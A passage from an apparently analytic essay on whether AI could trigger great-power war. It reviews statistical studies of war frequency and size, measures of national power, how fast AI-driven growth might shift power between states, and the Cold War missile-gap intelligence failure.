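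The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI has limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. As long as only a few actors have the best tools, those tools will mostly strengthen states that are already powerful, as Gartzke predicted. Kello's worry about criminals and militants would become much more serious if equally capable models spread without such limits.

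### The cyber precedent as a guide to AI

The cyber case gives good reason to doubt that AI-assisted hacking will decide a conflict between major powers by itself. For thirty years people inferred political results from technical possibilities, and the results were mostly smaller and shorter-lived than they expected. The case also shows why forecasters should specify in advance the outcome they are predicting. Predictions of a cyber revolution first concerned battlefields, then crippling strikes on whole countries, and then harm short of war, so no failure ever counted clearly against the idea.

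The cyber precedent is a poor guide to how often attacks will happen or who will carry them out, because nearly all of the record comes from a time when people did the skilled work. It also does not cover most of what AI might do. Engineers can restore a power grid in six hours, but that is not evidence about whether AI will speed up a rival's research, weapons design or economic growth.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects. Gartzke argued that temporary damage is useful only to an attacker who can exploit the time it buys. In a close race to build more capable AI, the attacker could use that time to get ahead without sending soldiers. Gartzke's argument may therefore mislead readers who take it to mean that sabotage is unimportant because the damage is temporary.

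## What the statistics of past wars can support

A forecaster who fears that a race for better AI will end in war needs to know how often large wars happen anyway. For more than a decade, some researchers have thought that war has been in decline since the mid-twentieth century, while others think the decades since 1945 could be a run of luck. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, links the first view to liberalism and the second to realism, so the dispute also bears on which theory to trust.

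### The decline-of-war thesis

The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) made the best-known case that violence has declined. His argument about war concentrated on two periods. The "Long Peace", a name he took from John Lewis Gaddis, is the period since 1945, during which the great powers have not fought one another. It began in 1953 if China already counted as a great power when it fought the Americans in Korea. The "New Peace" followed the end of the Cold War.

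Pinker's other main measure is war deaths per person. A war that kills a million people counts for half as much in a world of eight billion as in a world of four billion. This measures a person's risk of dying in a war, but it can fall even if the numbers of wars and deaths stay the same.

According to a book review published by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Pinker describes an uneven, reversible decline in war, mostly since 1945, and thinks human nature has stayed much the same while trade and stronger states have changed people's circumstances. Critics sometimes misdescribe his thesis as a claim that people are steadily becoming more peaceful. Pinker also accepted that a war killing 100 million people, though extremely unlikely, was "not astronomically unlikely".

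### How a power law describes war

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, found two regularities in the wars of 1820 to 1945. New wars began at random, at a constant average rate, and their sizes followed a power law. Under a power law, the chance that a war kills at least x people, given that it kills at least some minimum number xmin, is

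P(X ≥ x) = (x ÷ xmin)^−(α − 1)

The lower the power law's exponent α, the more common enormous wars are. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated α using 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, taken from Correlates of War, a standard database that leaves out wars with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) reports that the power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with an α of 1.53.

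The Second World War, with 16,634,907 recorded battle deaths, was about 2,356 times as large as this minimum. The probability that a war in the fitted range is at least that large is therefore 2,356^−0.53 ≈ 1.6%, or about 1 in 61. Given Clauset's margin of error for α (±0.07), the probability could be between 0.9% and 2.8%.

Most people's intuitions come from quantities like height, which vary much less. Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law with the same average as now, 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

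If α is below 2, the average size of a war is infinite. With α at 1.53, wars at least ten times as large are about 30% as common (10^−0.53 ≈ 0.30). Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before (10 × 0.30), and the total grows without limit. If α were 2.5, each increase would add only about a third as many as the one before, and the total would be finite. The threshold is 2 because the average is the integral of x times its probability density, which is proportional to x^−α. For α below 2, this integral up to a size M grows like M^(2 − α), which has no limit.

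In practice, the average size of past wars is a poor guide to the future, because one more enormous war could change it completely.

### Studies that find no trend

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb counted civilians as well as soldiers, and included mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The tail of their distribution is nearly as heavy as Clauset's, with an exponent of about 1.67 in his notation.

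The true average must still be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that a war killing everyone would lie at infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched data, and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to the 2015 world population, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, but their corrected estimate was 36.9 million. The historical record probably understates how deadly war is, because it is too short to include the worst that could happen.

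Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average. If they happen at random, a gap of 60 years or more should occur about half the time (e^(−60/93) ≈ 0.52). Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data were "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) claims that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing. That claim is too strong, because failing to find a trend in sparse data doesn't show that there was none.

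Clauset tested whether the Long Peace could have arisen by chance. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Such a war began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which nothing about war ever changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940.

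Clauset estimates that the present pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Even if no large war had broken out anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. He told Nautilus, a science magazine, that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might shorten the wait somewhat.

He also estimates a 43% chance of at least one war the size of the Second World War in any century. One of the 95 wars in his data was that large. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, so a century has about 52.4 wars, and 1 − (94/95)^52.4 ≈ 0.43. This estimate depends heavily on a single event, because the same method would have given a chance of zero if the Second World War had not happened.

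The American political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion about large wars in *Only the Dead* (2019). He fitted one power law to wars before the end of the Second World War and another to wars since, and could not show that their exponents differed. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* describes his simplest argument. Systemic wars, which engulf the international system, have occurred about twice a century over the past five centuries, which implies a 2% chance each year. At that rate, seventy years without one would happen about 24% of the time (0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.24). The peace would have to last about 150 years before luck became an unlikely explanation (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

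Braumoeller did find changes in how often states start conflicts. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate, excluding the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. He attributed peaceful periods to international orders, such as the Concert of Europe after Napoleon's defeat. Orders can break down, so his results give no reason to expect the recent fall to last.

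### Studies that find a change

Clauset's fitted power law covers only the 51 largest wars. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all 95 wars and found that the most likely date for a change was 1950, after which wars tended to be smaller. The date is very uncertain. According to *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), 1939 and 1965 were also likely candidates.

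In a blog post for the University of Oslo, Nils Lid Hjort described an earlier version of this analysis, applied to Clauset's 51 largest wars. The most likely date of the change was February 1965, early in the American war in Vietnam. The exponent α was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. Even a small difference in α has a large effect on the estimated chance of another world war. The last column of the table assumes 28 wars per century in the fitted range, the average for 1823 to 2003.

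| Wars used to estimate α | α | Chance that one war reaches Second World War size | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 1.53 | 1.6% | 37% |
| 37 before February 1965 | 1.45 | 3.0% | 58% |
| 14 after February 1965 | 1.93 | 0.07% | 2% |

The 2% is encouraging, but it comes from only fourteen wars. Hjort calculated that chance would produce a difference this large between the two groups only 0.7% of the time, but that calculation assumes he chose the date in advance, and he had actually searched for the date that made the difference clearest. Two tests that allowed for any date did not reach the usual 5% standard. The average size of a war is also still infinite when α is 1.93.

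### Why the results differ

For the nineteenth century, the Correlates of War dataset counts a war as interstate only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore lists no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and shows China at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars. This makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later decline in war.

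*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the rate before 1951, there would have been about 82 wars between 1951 and 2011, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000. There were 28 wars above the median size of 4,178 soldiers killed, compared with about 40 expected, and the chance of so few is roughly 3%.

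The decline disappears among the largest wars. In the database, ten wars killed more than 100,000 soldiers in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the next 61 years, or about one every fifteen years in both periods. Fourteen wars are too few to rule out a moderate decline, and Spagat and colleagues show that even for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30% drop more than half the time. But their strongest evidence of a decline concerns small and medium-sized wars, and people who worry about AI rivalry mostly fear a very large one.

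Their choice of 1950 also helps their case, because it puts the Korean War in the earlier, more violent period. They defend the date with historical evidence that the superpowers learned from that war to keep their wars limited. The argument is reasonable, although they made it after statisticians had picked out 1950.

Armies have also become better at saving the wounded, and the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that this explains some of the fall in battle deaths. Spagat and colleagues reply that the lives saved are part of the decline and don't count against it. They are right if the question is how many soldiers will die, but Fazal's objection holds if the question is whether states will fight.

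Scaling war deaths by world population is likely to show a decline over time. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people, when the world's population was about 240 million. Scaled to the population of 2015, that is 389 million deaths, compared with 228 million for the Second World War. The 13 million figure might also be ten times too high, because it comes from tax records, and the rebellion may have killed many of the officials who compiled them.

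Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population implies that a war in Yemen should kill more people when Canada's population grows. Spagat and colleagues answer that researchers have good reason to compare murders per head. Deaths per head measure the danger to an individual, but unscaled counts are better for forecasting whether a large war will happen.

Clauset's 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. A critic could instead ask for the chance of one after 1939. His 181 years of data include 24 large wars. If each had been equally likely to begin in any year, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10%. That figure is too low, because people chose to test this period after noticing the Long Peace, but the gap between 10% and 62% shows how much the result depends on the question.

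Clauset also starts by assuming that nothing changed and requires strong evidence to abandon that assumption. Spagat and colleagues instead calculated the probability that wars of all sizes had become less frequent after 1950. They got 91% when they used 1800 to 1950 as the baseline and 79% when they used 1900 to 1950. Probabilities like these are more useful to a forecaster than a test of statistical significance.

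### Conflict in 2025

Clauset's data stop in 2003 and Project Mars in 2011, and the world has since become more violent. *UCDP* (2026), the annual announcement of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023, including the clashes between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel. The program counts a conflict once it has killed 25 people in a year, and 13 of the 65 killed at least 1,000 that year and so counted as wars, the most since 1992.

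Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), which also uses Uppsala's data, gives a 2025 total of more than 255,000. Since even these recent totals differ by about 4%, it is unsurprising that estimates for the eighth century differ tenfold.

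These figures weaken the case for Pinker's New Peace more than the case for the Long Peace. The great powers still have not fought one another, and war deaths per person remain far below those of the world wars. Uppsala recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, about 62% of all battle-related deaths that year. The total implies about 1.9 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with about 120 per 100,000 a year in the Second World War.

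The war in Ukraine is large by Clauset's definition, and it appears to be the only large war between states that began from 2004 to 2025. Those 22 years would have had an average of 1.7 such wars at the post-1939 rate and 3.5 at the earlier rate. One war fits the lower rate better, but there would still be about a 13% chance of one or none at the higher rate.

### Forecasting where violence will occur

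Some researchers forecast particular conflicts instead of long-run trends. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the best-known system, ViEWS. Every month it forecasts the number of deaths from fighting in each country, up to three years ahead. Its models use data on recent violence in a country and its neighbours, and political and economic data.

Such models are good at identifying where violence will continue, because most conflicts active this month will still be active next month. They are much worse at predicting when fighting will begin in a country that has been at peace, which the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They found that recent conflict predicts further conflict so strongly that it hides weaker warning signs, and that news reports somewhat improve predictions for countries with no recent violence.

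A forecaster who always predicts no change will therefore score well. If 35 of 200 countries have a conflict one year, and the next year three of them no longer do but three others do, that forecaster will be right about 194 countries (97%) but miss all three new conflicts.

Researchers can also predict how the sizes of attacks will be distributed within a war. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* does this for some conflicts using data from others. Every modern conflict seems capable of producing very large attacks, even after years of small ones. The method works only for conflicts already under way.

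A war between the United States and China over AI would be the onset of a new conflict, of a kind absent from recent data. The detailed records of violence used to train ViEWS begin in 1989, and no great powers have fought each other since then.

### Base rates for a war over AI

The Long Peace gives some reason to expect peace, but not much. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the yearly risk of a systemic war is still 2% and a 50% chance that nuclear weapons have cut it to 0.5%. The chance of no such war from 1945 to 2026 is 19% in the first case (0.98⁸¹) and 67% in the second (0.995⁸¹). The peace therefore favours the lower risk by about 3.4 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 77%. The chance of a systemic war in the next ten years is then about 8%, because there is still a 23% chance that the yearly risk is 2%.

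Clauset's results could support using an old base rate even for a new technology. Between 1823 and 2003, the world acquired railways, mass nationalism, bombers and nuclear weapons, but he could not detect any change in how often wars began or how large they became, and AI may not change this either. But Clauset cannot explain the stability, and suggests that it may be a coincidence, with Europe becoming more peaceful as other regions became less so. His test is also too weak to detect moderate changes. The rate of large wars halved after 1939, and he says it would take another century or more to be sure that this was not luck. If AI doubled the rate, statisticians might need just as long to detect the change.

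The number of wars could also fall while the worst possible war becomes worse. A post on the charity evaluator GiveWell's blog argues that although the world has become much less violent, the maximum damage from catastrophic risks, including AI, is increasing. Clauset's data can't be used to estimate that maximum, because none of the wars in them involved such technology on both sides.

A forecaster can use past wars to estimate the danger from old causes, such as disputed territory, but has to estimate any danger from AI separately. Suppose the risk from old causes is the 8% above and the risk from AI is 2%, the invented figure for a preventive attack in the earlier example, and that any such attack would lead to a systemic war. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk over ten years is about 10% (1 − 0.92 × 0.98). The 8% is based partly on five centuries of wars, but no historical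 record supports the 2%. If AI also makes the old disputes more or less dangerous, the 8% is wrong, and a forecaster cannot use past wars to work out by how much.

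## How fast national power shifts

AI could make old disputes more dangerous if it changed the balance of power faster than governments could adjust. Theorists developed most of IR theory from cases in which power shifted over decades, such as Germany's rise before 1914. Forecasters who apply those theories to AI usually assume, without saying so, that power will keep shifting at about that pace.

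### Measuring power

Scholars often measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from the Correlates of War project, also the source of Clauset's list of wars. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country's CINC score is the average of its shares of the world total for each component. A country with half the world's iron and steel production and 10% of each of the other five components would score about 17% ((50 + 5 × 10) ÷ 6).

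The index gives steel as much weight as military spending and doesn't include technology. AI would affect it only indirectly, for instance through the electricity that data centres use. The index gives poor people the same weight as rich ones. It put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States throughout the 1980s. It is also sensitive to mistakes. A single typing error in the figure for Russia's military personnel in 2000 raised the country's score from 0.05 to 0.11.

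The index's compilers also relied on gradual change to fill gaps. According to notes reproduced by Our World in Data, a statistics website, they often had no troop figure for 1 January and used one from another date, because the numbers usually changed slowly, though they made allowances for war.

GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year, responds faster and is easier to interpret. But a large, poor country needs most of its output to feed and house its people, so its government can't turn much of it into power. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley argues for measuring power by subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. Nobody has full accounts of either, so he multiplies GDP by GDP per head as a shortcut.

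In 1913, Germany's GDP was only 6% larger than Russia's, at $280 billion against $265 billion in 1990 prices, according to Broadberry and Klein's *Aggregate and Per Capita GDP in Europe, 1870-2000* (2011). But Germany's GDP per head was $4,181 against Russia's $1,551, so Beckley's measure makes it about 2.8 times as powerful. Germany did go on to defeat Russia in the First World War. The measure equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have the same GDP and one has half as many people, the less populous one counts as exactly twice as powerful. Its weakness is that no theory explains why the penalty for population should be that size.

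Even which country is ahead today depends on the measure. The GDP figures below come from the World Bank, and the last two rows apply Beckley's shortcut to them.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| CINC, 2012 | About 160% |
| GDP adjusted for price differences, 2024 | About 130% |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2024 | About 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head, adjusted for prices, 2024 | About 40% |
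| GDP × GDP per head, at market rates, 2024 | About 10% |

The choice of measure also affects how fast power seems to shift. Beckley's shortcut squares GDP, so if two countries' populations are steady, the ratio of their measured power doubles in half the time the ratio of their GDPs takes to double.

### The pace of past shifts

If two economies grow at constant rates g₁ and g₂, the ratio of the first to the second after t years is

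R(t) = R(0) × e^((g₁ − g₂)t)

It doubles in ln 2 ÷ (g₁ − g₂) years, and ln 2 is about 0.693. A lead of 3 percentage points in growth therefore doubles the ratio in about 23 years, and a lead of 30 points in about 2.3 years. (The formula assumes continuous compounding. With ordinary annual growth of 33% and 3%, doubling takes about 2.7 years.)

The table applies this to GDP. The figures up to 1990 come from Broadberry and Klein, and those for China come from the World Bank. The 1998 figure for Russia is a rough one based on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

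| Economies compared | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Average growth gap (points a year) | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany to Britain, 1870–1913 | 79% | 122% | 1.0 | Doubles in 68 years |
| United States to Britain, 1870–1913 | 95% | 225% | 2.0 | Doubles in 34 years |
| China to United States, 2000–2021, at market rates | 12% | 75% | 8.7 | Doubles in 8 years |
| Soviet Union to United States, 1973–1990 | 43% | 34% | −1.3 | Halves in 51 years |
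| Soviet Union, then Russia, to United States, 1990–1998 | 34% | 9% | −17 | Halves in 4 years |

Germany's rise is the standard case of a dangerous power shift, and it was slow. Carreras and Josephson, in *Growing at the Production Frontier*, find that Germany's economy had overtaken Britain's by 1908. But they also estimate that the British Empire produced about $565 billion in 1913, against $288 billion for Germany and its colonies. Germany's economy was 22% larger than Britain's if colonies are excluded, but about half the size if they are included. On Beckley's measure, which also takes account of income per head, the two countries were almost exactly level because the British were still richer per head. Broadberry and Burhop note that Maddison's figures show British workers producing more than German ones until the Second World War.

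The United States gained on Britain twice as fast as Germany did, but the United States and Britain did not go to war. A fast shift in power is therefore not enough to cause a war, although one peaceful case can't rule out that speed makes war more likely.

China's rise against the United States was faster than either, though a stronger yuan and rising Chinese prices account for part of it. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2021 would have expected China to draw level around the beginning of 2025, but the rise stopped, and by 2024 the ratio of China's GDP to US GDP had fallen to about 64%.

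The Soviet collapse was faster still, but slow growth caused only a small part of it. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Moscow immediately lost the republics that had produced a little over 40% of Soviet output. The Russian economy then shrank for most of the decade. Broadberry and Klein find that income per head across the former Soviet Union fell by more than 4% a year in the 1990s, although they warn that figures for eastern Europe are less reliable than those for the west. War can have a similar effect. Germany's economy fell from 39% of the size of the American economy in 1937 to 22% in 1950.

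When power has shifted within a few years, it was because a country broke up or lost a war. No country in the table came close to a growth advantage of 30 points.

### Why AI might speed things up

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, a rate it has never reached. Output per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady pace for 150 years, but world growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. Davidson explains both with a feedback loop. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a country could spend its extra output on building more AI workers. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published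 the study, summarized its conclusion as "plausible but far from certain".

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to research in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that the amount of research people do grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of work AI can do grows hundreds of times faster. Total research would surge once AI contributed as much as human researchers. Rendall and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". They also report that more than half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

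A century of progress in a decade would not by itself shift power between states. Suppose technology now adds 1.5% a year to output and would add 15% at ten times the pace. If only one country had the faster progress, its output relative to the others' would double in about five years, but relative output wouldn't change if every country had it.

Davidson took up this problem in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger:

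Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. At any moment the economy grows at the rate kY, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, growing at first by 2% and 1% a year. The larger is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it can only hold for a while.

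Trade complicates this, since countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying the ratio of American to other output (1 to 3) by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

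The best-known projection of a fast shift is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most of the research at the leading American AI company during 2027. By autumn, research on AI algorithms is advancing about 50 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone, and superintelligence follows within months. A Chinese rival is about two months behind.

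AI 2027 included predictions for 2025, which its authors checked early in 2026. On the measures they could quantify, progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, and the scenario's final events would come in mid-2029, a year and a half late. That delay matters little to a government planning for the next decade. However, the authors graded themselves, and the first year tested their view of AI much more than their view of how states would respond to it.

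### Bottlenecks and copying

Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even a brilliant invention has to pass through procurement and production. As AI speeds up some steps, the steps it can't speed up take a growing share of the total time. If AI made 90% of the work of building a new weapon 100 times faster but the remaining 10% took as long as before, the whole job would be only about nine times faster (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100)). Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the job would be only ten times faster. In 2021, Davidson listed this kind of bottleneck as one of the main objections to explosive growth. The objection is weaker if AI-controlled robots can do the remaining physical work, which is why his projections assume that AI automates physical labour too.

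RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) emphasizes that AI needs infrastructure, investment and skilled people, which the existing great powers already have. Smaller countries are therefore unlikely to leap ahead. This argument is mainly about which countries gain, rather than how fast, and it is compatible with Davidson's view that the leader could pull away. RAND also cites a McKinsey forecast that AI could add about 16% to world output by 2030. Spread over twelve years, that would be about 1.2% a year. Even if only one country grew an extra 1.2 percentage points a year, its economy would take about 58 years to double in size relative to the rest.

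AI progress has also sped up AI research less so far than the boldest projections require. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that these feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. For example, a 10% improvement in AI might speed up research enough to produce a further 6%, then another 3.6%, and so on. The gains would add up to 25% (10 ÷ (1 − 0.6)) and then stop unless people kept adding effort of their own. There would be no such limit if each gain produced a larger one. The finding applies to AI in 2026, and the loops could become self-sustaining as AI does more of the research.

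Copying is the objection Davidson finds most convincing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology others had already invented. AI is also easy to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and rivals can train their own models on the answers of any system a company sells access to. Much of the physical production would also happen abroad. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers on how to make advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany.

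For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to stop American companies from making such sales, even though the sales would make the country richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying a leader's technology would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could get close to them. The commenter says even a small country could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of months or years and avoided attack or a severe trade embargo. This is possible, but it assumes that the leader can secure its AI systems against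 rivals' hackers. Keeping the research secret also wouldn't stop a rival from buying a product and taking it apart.

### A lag in time and a lead in growth

People often describe the AI race by how many months one side is behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so the gap is a rough guide to how far behind China's developers are, though it is little help in judging how many chips they have to run their models on.

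A constant lag does not compound. If the follower always reaches the leader's present level L years later, and both grow at rate g, the leader's advantage is

e^(gL)

which does not depend on how long the race has been going on. With a lag of four months (L = 1/3) and growth of 30% a year, the leader is about 11% ahead after one year and still about 11% ahead after ten. If the leader instead grew 30 points a year faster than the follower, it would be 35% ahead after one year and about 20 times the follower's size after ten, starting from equality.

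| Situation | Leader's size relative to follower after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month lag, both growing 30% a year | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| No initial lead, leader grows 30 points faster | 1.35 | 4.5 | 20 |

A country that can keep copying the leader, or whose own research keeps pace, does not fall steadily further behind. A four-month American lead in AI is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect American power to pull steadily away from China's.

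The advantage does grow, however, if growth accelerates. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 16 times ahead (2⁴) of a follower with the same four-month lag. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company's two-month lag equals more than eight years of research at the ordinary human pace, because research is running about 50 times faster (2 × 50 = 100 months). A short lag is reassuring only if progress stays much slower than this, or if the leader can't do anything irreversible before the follower catches up.

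Epoch's figure also compares how models perform on tests. An air force or a power company may take years to put the same model to use, so a state could be four months behind in AI capability and ten years behind in using it. A state that adopts the technology faster could be ahead on both.

### Which theories need slow change

Theories about balancing depend more than others on power shifting slowly. Waltz expected states to answer a growing rival by arming or finding allies, but a large weapons programme can take ten years or more. If the rival grows 3 percentage points a year faster, its relative size increases by about a third in ten years. If it grows 30 points faster, the increase is twentyfold, and weapons ordered at the start would arrive far too late.

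Power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, predicts the greatest danger when a dissatisfied challenger is about as strong as the leading state. His followers often define this as between 80% and 120% of the leading state's strength. A challenger crosses that zone in ln(1.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (g₁ − g₂) years, where g₁ is the challenger's annual growth rate and g₂ is the leading state's. Germany took about 40 years at its average growth gap with Britain. With a gap of 3 percentage points, the crossing would take 13.5 years, and with a gap of 30 points, only 16 months. The theory doesn't make clear whether a short crossing is safer, because there is less time for a crisis to occur, or more dangerous, because leaders have less time to deal with one.

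Institutionalist theories also depend on power shifting slowly, because a state that expects to dominate its rival within five years has less reason to care what the rival thinks of it. Constructivists who expect norms to restrain governments usually think norms take years or decades to spread.

Arguments about preventive war apply even more strongly to fast shifts in power than to slow ones. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, showed that concessions can often keep a declining state from attacking if its decline is gradual. Suppose its chance of winning a war will fall by 20 percentage points, and a war would destroy 10% of what the two sides are fighting over. If the fall takes twenty years, the state loses one point a year by waiting, and the rising state can make up for that with small concessions. If the fall takes one year, the loss is larger than what the war would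 destroy, and bargaining can fail. Between nuclear powers, the shift would have to be far larger or more threatening before an attack made sense. The declining state must also see the shift coming while it can still stop it.

The clearest sign that national power had stopped shifting slowly would be a leading, rich economy growing by more than 10% a year for two years in a row, in peacetime and without a slump to recover from. A large gap in growth rates isn't enough, because a country that is catching up can produce one, as China did in 2007 when it outgrew the United States by about 12 percentage points. The peacetime condition matters because American output also grew by more than 10% a year during the Second World War, when the government mobilized the economy. The growth should be visible in electricity, machinery and robots as well as in the revenue of AI companies. The balance of power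 would shift only if rivals failed to match this growth. If the United States and China both grew by 30% a year, the ratio between their economies would stay the same, even though daily life in both countries would change enormously.

GDP figures are published late, and officials revise them for years. If one economy grew 30 percentage points a year faster than another, a nine-month delay would hide a 25% change in the ratio between them (e^(0.3 × 0.75) ≈ 1.25). A government worried about a sudden shift would therefore look for earlier evidence in its rival's AI systems, which are much harder to measure than steel production.

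## Whether rivals can measure AI capabilities

Theories of balancing, deterrence and arms control assume that states can estimate each other's strength. A government won't balance against growth it hasn't noticed, and it has little reason to sign a limit on weapons nobody can count.

Poor measurement can also lead to war directly. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. If both agree that one has a 70% chance of winning, the stronger expects 60 from fighting (70 − 10) and the weaker expects 20 (30 − 10), so a peaceful split of 70 and 30 leaves both better off. If each thinks its own chance is 70%, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI will cause this kind of disagreement. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its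 systems.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies badly overestimated the Soviet force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for about four years, even though ICBMs should have been easy to count. The first Soviet model was huge and needed a lot of equipment around it. American radar could follow its test flights, and launch sites in the field looked much like those at the test range.

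The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that mass production of ICBMs had begun. Many Americans came to believe in a growing "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The table compares estimates from early 1960 with the true numbers, which come from an essay by two CIA analysts reproduced in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

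| Middle of | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force's estimate | Agencies' joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The agencies could watch the tests, but they didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these clumsy missiles and wait for a better model. They took continued testing as a sign that deployment would follow.

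American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts could not rule out missiles elsewhere. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such an effort. The Air Force answered that the agencies were missing the evidence. It stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, and its estimates were usually the highest. British analysts came closer to the truth about ICBMs using very similar evidence, so the Americans' errors came partly from their assumptions.

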